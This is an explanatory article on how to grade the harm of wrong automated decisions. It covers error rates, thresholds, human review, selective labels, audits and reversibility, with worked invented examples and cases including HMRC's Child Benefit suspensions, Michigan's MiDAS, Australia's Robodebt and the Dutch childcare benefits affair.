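# Grading the harm of wrong automated decisions, and telling real human review from a signature

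## Automated decisions, their errors and the people who review them

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or case that a computer system produces, or that a person adopts from a system's output. Public bodies use automated systems to stop benefit payments, employers to reject job applicants, insurers to refuse claims and hospitals to read medical scans. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a reviewer: a caseworker, recruiter, claims handler or radiologist who examines the output and may change it. Anyone who runs or regulates such a system has to ask how badly a wrong decision harms the person who receives it, and whether the reviewer reduces that harm or only signs off on the output.

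*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), counts fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making, alongside machine learning. If a human operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS treats the process as equivalent to an automated one. It does not class every system that gives recommendations as a decision-maker, but it advises organisations to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on the recommendations.

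### From a rule or a score to an outcome

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes three forms of automation. An organisation can turn rules that officials wrote into software, as a benefits office does when it automates its eligibility policy. It can train a system to copy people's informal judgments, as when software grades essays the way human graders do. Or it can have a system find patterns in past data that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and base decisions on the prediction.

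Hand-written rules produce errors too. Programmers mistranslate a policy or fill its gaps with guesses, and a form may have no field for an important fact. The chapter describes a case in a system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

Systems that learn from data usually produce a score before they produce a decision. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook, sets out the mathematics. Let X be what an agency knows about a claim. Let Y, which the agency does not know, be 1 if it is overpaying the claim and 0 if it is not. The ideal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of claims with features x on which the agency overpays. The system flags a claim if r(x) > t, where t is a threshold. The flag affects the claimant only once the agency attaches a consequence to it,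 such as a letter, an interview or a stopped payment.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let c₁ be the harm of flagging a correct claim and c₂ the harm of missing an overpaid one. Flagging does less expected harm than not flagging when r(x) × c₂ is greater than (1 − r(x)) × c₁, so the best threshold is t = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful flag does four times as much harm as a missed overpayment, the threshold rises to 0.8.

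### An invented benefits agency

In this invented example, an agency screens 100,000 claims a year and is overpaying 2,000 of them. Its system flags 5,000 claims and stops payment on each. Of those flags, 1,500 are right and 3,500 are wrong. The system misses the other 500 overpaid claims.

| | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, payment stops | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
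| Not flagged, payment continues | 500 | 94,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a flag on a claim that has nothing wrong with it. In each of the 3,500 false positives here, a person loses money they are entitled to. A false negative is an overpaid claim that the system lets through, and there are 500 here. "Positive" means only that the system reported the thing it was looking for.

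The same table gives very different rates depending on the denominator. The false positive rate, the share of correct claims that the system flags, is 3,500 out of 98,000, or 3.6%. The false negative rate, the share of incorrect claims that it misses, is 500 out of 2,000, or 25%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 1,500 out of 5,000, or 30%. The agency could truthfully say that it flags fewer than 4% of correct claims, and a claimants' lawyer could truthfully say that 70% of its flags are wrong.

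Overall accuracy is less useful than either figure. The system gets 96,000 of 100,000 claims right, or 96%, but a system that never flagged anyone would get 98% right and find no overpayments. *Classification* gives a similar example from road deaths, where a predictor that always forecasts no fatal accident for a given person is nearly always correct but worthless.

If the scores are sound probabilities, the average score among the flagged claims is 0.30, so the threshold can be no higher than that. By the formula for t, c₁ is then at most three-sevenths of c₂. An agency that chose this threshold by weighing the two kinds of error has, at least implicitly, treated a wrongful stop as less than half as bad as a missed overpayment.

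### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm a wrong decision does. Likelihood is how often such a decision happens. Risk combines the two. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions for the EU's AI Act, likewise defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The likelihood and severity of an error can vary independently. Suppose two claimants at the invented agency are both entitled to their money and both have a 3.6% chance of a wrongful stop. A missing payment would be a nuisance to the one who has savings, but more serious for the one who has rent due on Monday. A single error rate for the whole system therefore cannot describe the risk to either of them. The amount of money at stake is only part of severity, which also depends heavily on whether anyone can see the error, whether anyone can undo the outcome, and whether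 a later check would catch it.

The word "risk" has two other uses in this field that cause confusion. Statisticians call r(x) a "risk score", but at the agency it measures the chance of an overpayment, which is a risk to public funds, not to the claimant. They also use "classification risk" for the average cost of a system's results. If correct results cost nothing, that average at the agency is 0.035 × c₁ + 0.005 × c₂ per claim. The average is useful, but it can hide differences in severity because it assigns the same cost to all 3,500 wrongful stops.

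### A real case close to the invented one

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. From August 2025 it used Home Office matches between its claimants and airline passenger data to look for people who had been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October. HMRC later confirmed that 38% of these claimants were ineligible. It found 59% eligible or cleared them using tax records, and about 3% of cases were still open in April 2026.

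A time limit applied to matched records was enough to produce these errors. The passenger data included trips that people had booked but cancelled. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from Ireland could appear never to have returned.

The 2024 pilot had gone better. HMRC suspended 3,656 payments, and 39% of those claimants proved eligible. Before each suspension, experienced staff had checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. HMRC moved that check to the end of the process for the larger rollout, because it had to use temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them.

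The 59% could be too high or too low. During the rollout HMRC began to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some ineligible people may have been counted as eligible. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may not have emigrated. Published counts of the people wrongly stopped also differ. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, a short summary for the press, gives "over 8000" eligible claimants. The full report gives 14,156, made up of 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed as eligible and another 5,327 whom it cleared from tax records. The smaller figure appears to leave out the second group, though their payments had stopped too.

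HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making in any of this. Staff made each decision to suspend a payment, using guidance. Whether their involvement made a difference depends on their position and what it allowed them to do.

### Three places for a human

A person may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, so that, for example, no payment stops until an official agrees. A person can also supervise a system that runs without them and step in when something looks wrong. Or a person can hear appeals and reconsider a decision after the claimant complains.

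*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who is a necessary step in a decision from one who supervises the process. Engineers and lawyers usually speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", and Baum and Laux argue that these spatial images hide a causal distinction. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch.

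The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is easy to miss in an older, influential scale of automation, where the two are only one level apart. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux see this as a difference in kind, because an official who does nothing blocks the decision at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

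On this account, a mandatory signature is a gate even if the signer gives it little thought. The classification also depends on where one sets the boundaries of the process. Suppose the invented agency stops payment automatically after a flag, and an official must then confirm the end of the claim. That official is a gate for the termination but at best a switch for the stopped payment, which may be what causes the missed rent.

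Supervisors differ in when they act. A synchronous supervisor can intervene before an individual decision takes effect, even if the review happens in a batch at the end of the day. An asynchronous supervisor reads logs or weekly audits and corrects the system's future behavior. An anticipatory supervisor sets limits in advance, such as barring the system from stopping payments to certain households, and revises them based on results.

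Appeals have no category of their own in this taxonomy and don't fit neatly into the existing ones. Like a supervisor, an appeal officer is outside the default chain, but the officer acts on a single decision after it has taken effect. The claimant also has to start the process, so the officer never sees errors that claimants don't know about, lack the time to contest, or have no reason to contest because they are being overpaid.

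### Can supervision protect better than a signature in every case?

Baum and Laux dispute that a person who must approve every decision gives more protection than one who only watches. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations and intervene to reduce risk substantially. An official who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgment does not meet that description. Such approval is a nominal sign-off, given by a person who has no practical chance of finding or correcting an error. A well-run supervisory arrangement may therefore protect people better than a formal step in each decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the distinction and argues that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

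*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the arrangements differently. It describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, which degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. It says supervision depends on vigilance, which declines over time. The two positions are closer than they look, since both accept that a person can sign off without real review, and Baum and Laux concede that watching a process from outside may make effective oversight harder. They make only the conceptual claim that good supervision *may* do better than poor approval.

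At the invented agency, an official who must approve every flag does worse than a supervisor who checks a random 1,000 of the 5,000 only if the official catches fewer than one in five wrong flags. Suppose the supervisor examines the 1,000 properly before the payments stop and reverses every wrong one. About 700 will be wrong, which leaves 2,800 wrongful stops. An official who signs all 5,000 flags unread leaves 3,500, but one who reads them all and catches one wrong flag in five also prevents 700. Even if all 1,000 flags the supervisor chose were wrong, an official who caught 29% of the wrong flags would match the result. A mediocre gate can therefore prevent as many wrongful stops as an excellent switch, but it requires reading five times as many files.

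The stronger argument for supervision is that a supervisor can correct a pattern of errors. At HMRC, staff approved the suspensions one at a time, and 14,156 people who were eligible, or whom tax records later cleared, still lost their payments for a time. The outcome changed when managers intervened from outside that routine. At the end of October 2025 they stopped new enquiries and brought back a simplified tax-record check, which reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. For the next rollout they excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland, a correction no official could have made by approving or refusing a single file. This is only one case, and the supervision was slow. HMRC acted after claimants' calls had surged and weeks after the first payments had stopped.

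One person often has to be both gate and supervisor. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these roles, because someone who keeps a process running loses critical distance from it. They suggest having a separate overseer at a higher level look at aggregate patterns, and designing the system to show staff where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark. A person's position also does not determine how they think, so Baum and Laux's test is whether the reviewer could in principle have reached the same judgment without the system. A judge who weighs a reoffending score against the case file passes this test. A clinician whose sense of danger has formed over years of seeing an alarm system's predictions may not, and may miss the same patients that the alarm misses.

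## Can anyone see that a decision was wrong?

An organisation can correct only the errors that someone notices. How observable an error is depends on four things: whether a true answer ever appears to compare with the decision, how long it takes to appear, who sees it, and whether that person can report it to someone able to act. The two kinds of error at the invented benefits agency differ on all four.

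| | Wrongful stop (3,500 a year) | Missed overpayment (500 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Does a true answer appear? | Yes, once someone looks at the claimant's documents | Only if someone happens to check the claim |
| How long does it take? | Days or weeks after the payment fails to arrive | Until an audit, or never |
| Who sees it? | The claimant | Perhaps the claimant, but nobody at the agency |
| Can that person report it? | Yes, if the notice arrives and explains the decision | Yes, but the claimant would lose money by doing so |

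The longer an error goes unnoticed, the longer the affected person goes without money and the more people the system repeats the mistake on. The agency's 3,500 wrongful stops come to about 290 a month. A single faulty rule that caused them all would affect about 290 people if managers noticed and fixed it after a month, and about 7,000 if they took two years.

People can also notice a bad outcome without being able to tell that it was an error. A job applicant learns of a rejection at once but never sees how the other candidates compared.

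### When the decision prevents the answer

When a lender approves applicants, it learns over the following years which of them repay, so it can count the defaults that follow bad approvals. It never lends to the applicants it refuses, so nobody finds out whether refusing them was a mistake.

Statisticians call the true outcome of a case its label. When earlier decisions determine which labels are observed, they call it the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this happens in lending. The lender computes a score f(X) from an applicant's features X, approves the applicant (O = 1) if the score reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise refuses (O = 0). Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not. The lender observes Y only when O = 1, so it can estimate P(Y = 0 | O = 1), the share of approved borrowers who default, but has no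 data on P(Y = 1 | O = 0), the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. More applications handled the same way would not help, because the lender would not observe Y for the new refusals either.

Bail decisions have the same structure. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) wanted to compare an algorithm with judges, who jail or release defendants based on what they expect the defendants to do if released. Data on later crimes exist only for the defendants whom judges released. In child welfare, by contrast, outcomes are missing for the cases where staff did not intervene. As *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out, some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, appear only for children whose cases staff chose to investigate, so a wrongly dismissed report can leave no trace. The benefits agency has the same gap as the child welfare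 office, because it checks only the claims it flags.

The gap is harder to correct statistically when the people making the decisions know things that the data omit. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical files, but 40 of them have family in court offering support. If released, four of those 40 would reoffend, compared with 30 of the other 60. If a judge releases only the 40, the recorded reoffending rate for young defendants is 10%. If a system learned from this record and released all 100, 34% would reoffend.

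*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard adjustments for a biased sample often fail here even when the file contains everything relevant. These adjustments typically give extra weight to approved cases that resemble refused ones. For example, if a lender approves one in ten applicants of some type, each approved applicant can count for ten. This doesn't work when the lender refuses every applicant of that type, because there are no approved cases to weight.

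One proposal is that where experienced staff nearly always make the same decision about a type of case, the modeller treats that decision as if it were the outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this in simulations of a child maltreatment hotline, where the researchers could generate the true outcome for every case. Models that learned from outcomes were less accurate when the researchers hid the outcomes of cases that staff had screened out. The consistency method did best except in the conditions where it is expected to fail. Its weakness outside a simulation is that experts can agree and be wrong, and the method then treats their mistake as the true outcome.

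### How retraining hides the error further

Organisations retrain their systems on recent cases, most simply by using only those with known outcomes. Suppose a lender's first model underrates self-employed applicants and approves hardly any. The next model is trained on data with hardly any self-employed borrowers, so it has little evidence that could raise their scores. Tests on the same data won't reveal the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit models on approved applicants gives a systematically false picture of how accurate and fair the models are for everyone who applies.

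The benefits agency has a worse version of this problem if its database marks every unflagged claim as correct. Its records would then show 1,500 overpayments last year, all found by the system. The agency would calculate a false negative rate of zero instead of the real 25%, and an accuracy of 96.5% instead of 96%.

Now suppose 200 of the 500 missed overpayments come from a group of 400 claimants who rent out a room. Half of this group is overpaid, but the system gives them all low scores and flags none. All 400 appear in the training file as correct claims, so the retrained system learns that people who rent out rooms are almost never overpaid and scores them even lower. If the agency leaves unflagged claims out of the file, it avoids the false labels but has no examples of the group.

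A better system would look worse on these records, because if it flagged the 200 overpaid claims, the agency would count them as new false positives. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

### How much a clean audit proves

The agency can find missed overpayments by checking a random sample of unflagged claims. Suppose it checks 300 of the 95,000 and every one is correct. The system could still be missing some overpayments, because a sample of this size can't rule out a low error rate.

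If a share p of the unflagged claims is wrong, the chance that a random claim is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n random claims are all correct is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate reasonably compatible with an audit that finds no errors is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 claims and no errors, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. One percent of 95,000 is 950 claims, nearly twice the number the agency is actually missing.

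The real error rate is 500 missed overpayments in 95,000 claims, or 0.53%. At that rate, an audit of 300 claims would find no errors about one time in five (0.9947³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.21). The agency would need to check about 570 claims to have a 95% chance of finding even one error, and many more to estimate the number. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 16 errors, from which the agency could estimate a total of roughly 250 to 750.

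The calculation assumes that the agency picks claims at random and that its auditors find every error in them. If they find only half, an audit of 300 claims that finds no errors still allows an error rate of up to about 2%, or 1,900 claims. An audit of claims that looked suspicious, or that someone complained about, gives no such limit for the rest.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, traces the system to the recession after 2008. Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3%, the state unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state Auditor General found that the agency might have overlooked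 millions of dollars in overpayments. The state wanted to catch errors that nobody reports, but MiDAS made a large number of wrongful accusations.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The system flagged a discrepancy in a claimant's records, generated a questionnaire, reached a finding through "logic trees" (fixed sequences of if-then rules), issued a notice and started collection, which could mean seizing tax refunds or wages. Staff could perform any stage except generating the questionnaire. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling, adds that failing to return the questionnaire led to a fraud finding. MiDAS therefore treated claimants who never saw the questionnaire the same as those who had something to hide.

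The two lead plaintiffs in the main lawsuit discovered the errors in their cases at different times, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency accused Grant Bauserman of misleading it and demanded $19,910, and he knew at once that this was wrong. He protested in time through the agency's website, but the state's hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. The agency declared its findings void on September 30, 2015, almost ten months after the accusation, and later returned his money. Teddy Broe found out late that the agency had ruled against him in July 2014 and assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. He wrote to appeal in April 2015, explaining that he had not received the agency's earlier messages.

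Judges who heard appeals had evidence of a wider problem by the spring of 2014. Government Technology reported that from then on claimants were showing them records that disproved fraud findings, which the claimants had already submitted to the agency and the agency had not considered. A ruling could correct one case, but MiDAS kept deciding others. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. Judges had first seen the contrary evidence more than a year earlier.

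An official count of the errors took longer still. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December that the state had re-examined some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged and found that 93% of those re-examined were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) puts the count at 20,965 out of 22,427. A fuller review followed in August 2017, covering cases that claimants had not appealed. The table combines figures from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) with the total from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

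| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (43,928 cases) |

The commonly quoted 93% figure covers only the cases that the state reviewed first. The agency said that in most of the reversals in its 2017 review, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so the figure does not mean that 93% of the accused were owed all their benefits. In those cases, MiDAS correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, which was the basis for the penalty.

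The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, though the agency may have sent them a different kind of case. Either way, they left many errors uncorrected. The agency was also reviewing its own work. It looked only at people MiDAS had accused, so its review could not show how many real frauds the system had missed.

None of these 62,784 findings had been challenged, so the absence of an appeal was very poor evidence that a finding was right. Many people may not have known enough to object. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that state auditors found the agency had not given accused claimants adequate notice in 2014, which prevented them from appealing in time.

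Three lawsuits followed. The agency settled a federal case in February 2017. The agreement made permanent the practices the agency had adopted after the shutdown, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In the Cahoo case, four claimants sued contractors and agency staff. A federal appeals court ruled for the agency supervisors in 2023 because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

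Bauserman and Broe's class action, which began in 2015, took more than eight years. A lower court dismissed it as filed too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit ran from the moment the agency took someone's property, which saved both men's claims but excluded a third plaintiff. The State of Michigan acknowledged in *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) that the ruling also reduced the number of people who could share in a settlement. In July 2022 the same court held, 4 to 3, that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr puts the number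 of plaintiffs at about 3,000, out of roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused.

### Finding the errors that nobody reports

A small random audit could have exposed MiDAS quickly. If 85% of its unaided fraud findings were wrong, auditors who checked ten at random as carefully as the later reviewers did would have found eight or nine errors. Rare errors take far more work to find. If a full check takes two hours, checking the benefits agency's sample of 3,000 unflagged claims takes 6,000 hours, about four people's work for a year, and finds 16 overpayments. The agency must also ask nearly 3,000 people who have done nothing wrong to prove it. It can reduce the work by checking more of the claims that scored just below the threshold and fewer of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Every claim must keep some chance of selection, or the audit will miss the groups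 that the system scores lowest, such as the people renting out rooms.

Audits work when the true answer already exists, as it does for an overpayment, but no audit can establish whether a refused borrower would have repaid. To learn that, a lender has to decide a small random share of cases without the system, or against its advice. Suppose it would normally refuse 10,000 applicants a year, but lends to 200 of them chosen by lottery. If 120 repay, it can estimate that about 60% of the whole group would do so, give or take seven percentage points. It would bear the losses on the other 80 loans. The benefits agency could likewise send a random 1,000 claims to officials who cannot see the system's flags. If they checked thoroughly, they would find about 20 overpayments, including about five that the system would have missed. The agency would also have training data that the system had not selected.

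Many people object to such lotteries because two applicants in the same position get different outcomes by chance, and neither agreed to take part in an experiment. Other people may also be at risk, for example if a court releases a defendant at random and the defendant then attacks someone. Supporters reply that a system already harms people when it refuses them on untested scores, and that without a lottery nobody can tell how often it does so needlessly.

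That reply is strongest when the draw can only help the person selected. The agency could keep paying a random 100 of its 5,000 flagged claimants while it checked their claims. On average, 70 of them would avoid a wrongful stop, and 30 overpaid claims would continue for a few more weeks. Lending is a harder case, because a borrower who wins the lottery and defaults ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. Randomly stopping payments to people the system did not flag is much harder to defend, since a random audit can check their claims while payments continue.

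Organisations can follow up rejected cases instead of using a lottery. A lender can check credit records to see whether the people it refused repaid someone else. This is cheaper, but it raises privacy concerns and covers only applicants whom another lender approved, perhaps on different terms, so selection bias remains, though it is milder. A benefits agency can telephone people who never answered its letters before treating their silence as an admission. This takes staff time, but it would reach people like Broe.

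Organisations can also use differences in how strict their own staff are. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called contraction. Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 similar applicants, and the lenient one approves 90 while the strict one approves 80. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 90, whose outcomes the lender knows, and removes the ten that the model rates riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 80 defaulted than of the strict officer's 80, the model chose better at the same approval rate. The method needs no experiment, but it depends on officers receiving comparable cases, and it can't show whether the ten applicants the lenient officer refused would have repaid.

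## Can a wrong decision be undone?

Once someone has found an error, the organisation still has to repair its effects. People mean at least four things when they call a decision reversible: the organisation can change its record, restore the benefit it withheld, put the person back where they would have been without the error, or do that before further harm follows.

Suppose the invented benefits agency wrongly stops a claimant's $900 payment on March 1. She can't pay the rent due on March 3, so her landlord charges a $40 late fee. She borrows $300 for food at a cost of $45 in interest. On March 18 the landlord gives her notice to leave. An official reads her documents on March 22 and agrees that she was entitled to the money, which reaches her on March 25.

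| Meaning of "reversible" | Does the agency manage it? |
|---|---|
| It can change the record | Yes, on March 22 |
| It can restore the benefit | Yes, on March 25 |
| It can put her back where she would have been | Not by paying the $900, because she is still $85 short and may lose her home |
| It can do so before further harm follows | No, because the fee, the loan and the notice all came first |

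The agency would count this as a corrected error in its statistics. Even if it also paid the $85 and persuaded the landlord to withdraw the notice, she would still have gone more than three weeks without the money.

### How reversibility declines with time

On March 2 the agency could have undone the same mistake completely. A decision tends to become harder to undo in steps, on the dates when other people act on it. The rent date is one such step, and an eviction would be a much larger one. For a rejected job applicant, the important date is when the employer hires someone else, because undoing the rejection would then mean taking the job from that person.

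How quickly these dates matter depends on the claimant's savings. Suppose that, of the 3,500 people whose payments the agency wrongly stops each year, 1,400 could manage without the money for less than a week, 1,050 for one to four weeks, and the rest for longer. If the agency takes four weeks to correct each error, 2,450 people run out of money first. If it takes one week, 1,400 do. The agency repays all 3,500 in both cases, so a count of repayments would not show the difference. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions take into account both how long an effect lasts and how reversible it is. Human rights specialists call harm that nobody can put right "irremediable".

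### Cancelling a decision before it takes effect

The agency could instead write to each flagged claimant and stop the payment after 14 days unless the claimant shows they are entitled to it. If the agency cancels the decision within those 14 days, the harm to the claimant is little more than the time and worry of answering a letter.

If half of the 3,500 wrongly flagged claimants reply and the agency reads their documents in time, it avoids 1,750 wrongful stops. But it also keeps paying the 1,500 overpaid claimants for another two weeks. At $225 a week, that costs at most $675,000, or about $386 for each wrongful stop avoided, and the agency may recover some of it later.

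A period for objecting works only if the letter arrives, the claimant has time to answer, and the agency delays every consequence until it has read the reply. In Michigan, claimants who never saw the fraud questionnaire had no real chance to object.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Officials took benefit recipients' income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while she was claiming. If a recipient did not explain the difference, the government raised a debt against them. It could then take money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

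The Australian government has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. Justice Beach (2026), who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government continued the scheme despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging.

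The government first cancelled the debts and returned the money. In 2020 it agreed to repay more than A$720 million, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. In June 2021 a court approved the settlement, which added A$112 million. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this as interest, with legal costs included. That is less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid, and it covered the delay in returning their money, not what had happened to them in the meantime.

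A public inquiry that reported in July 2023 released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action then sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved a new settlement that provides A$475 million in compensation. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750. Some others can take A$1,000 if they show the debt caused them a loss. Claimants with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury.

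Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and individual payments from mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. The oldest debts will be about 13 years old by mid-2028.

TRT World reported that the inquiry found at least three known suicides. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. In The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, Felicity Button, a lead claimant, spoke of divorces, bankruptcies and "irreparable" mental health problems. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

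The Independent puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including the full A$1.76 billion in debts. By the court's figures, the government never collected about A$1 billion of those debts. Cancelling the uncollected debts corrected the record and removed a serious worry, but it did not give anyone money.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly stopped parents' childcare benefit and demanded back money it had already paid. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the minister responsible for the recovery operation, lists the signs of unfair treatment that assessors look for. They include stopping the benefit without assessing the parent's case individually, asking for too many documents, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. None of the signs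 depends on whether software or an official made the decision, so the figures for the affair do not separate automated decisions from human ones.

About 69,000 people had applied for redress by the end of 2023, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims. By February 2026 it had repaid all the benefit it had wrongly reclaimed from them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each also received at least €30,000. Officials had cancelled 98% of parents' public debts from the period and paid 97% of their private arrears, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

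These payments did not cover all the harm from the original decisions. Parents who lost a home, a job or their health can claim for further damage. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reported in March that about 19,000 parents had claimed and 3,300 had received compensation. Another 9,000 or so were waiting for a committee that assesses actual losses, and the government estimated that clearing the queue would take 15 more years.

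The government therefore asked parents in that queue to choose one of two faster routes that pay standard amounts for particular kinds of damage. Parents can still ask for an individual calculation, but they must show that the benefit decision caused the loss and how large it was, and the result may be lower than the standard offer. Standard amounts match each family's loss less exactly, but many families would have little use for a precise award that arrives in 2041.

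Even the faster routes are behind schedule. The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation that runs one of the routes was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 claims it had in July would take about two years. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled in June that financial penalties for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. In October the government sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps and time limits for municipal support, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

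In one family, the harm spread from a mother to her children. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the partisan website De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a court ruling of November 25, 2026. The tax authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from the mother, part of it correctly. It also took money from her housing and healthcare benefits. From 2017 to 2022 it seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute. She eventually received €197,092, which she said all went on debts. The court held that the state must also compensate her three children for their own damage, because it should have foreseen that the whole family would suffer. It called the case exceptional, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling.

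### Who pays for the reversal

The person who suffered the error is usually the first to spend time and effort on undoing it. Robodebt recipients had to explain discrepancies that the averaging had created, and those who now want more than a fixed payment must supply evidence of their losses. Dutch parents who want an individual calculation have a similar burden, though the state pays for their lawyers.

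In Australia, the government is paying up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and A$60 million in administration on top of the compensation. A company that financed the lawsuit receives A$35 million out of the compensation. After that and some smaller deductions, about A$440 million remains. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment can't be much more than A$3,500. Any money left over goes back to the government.

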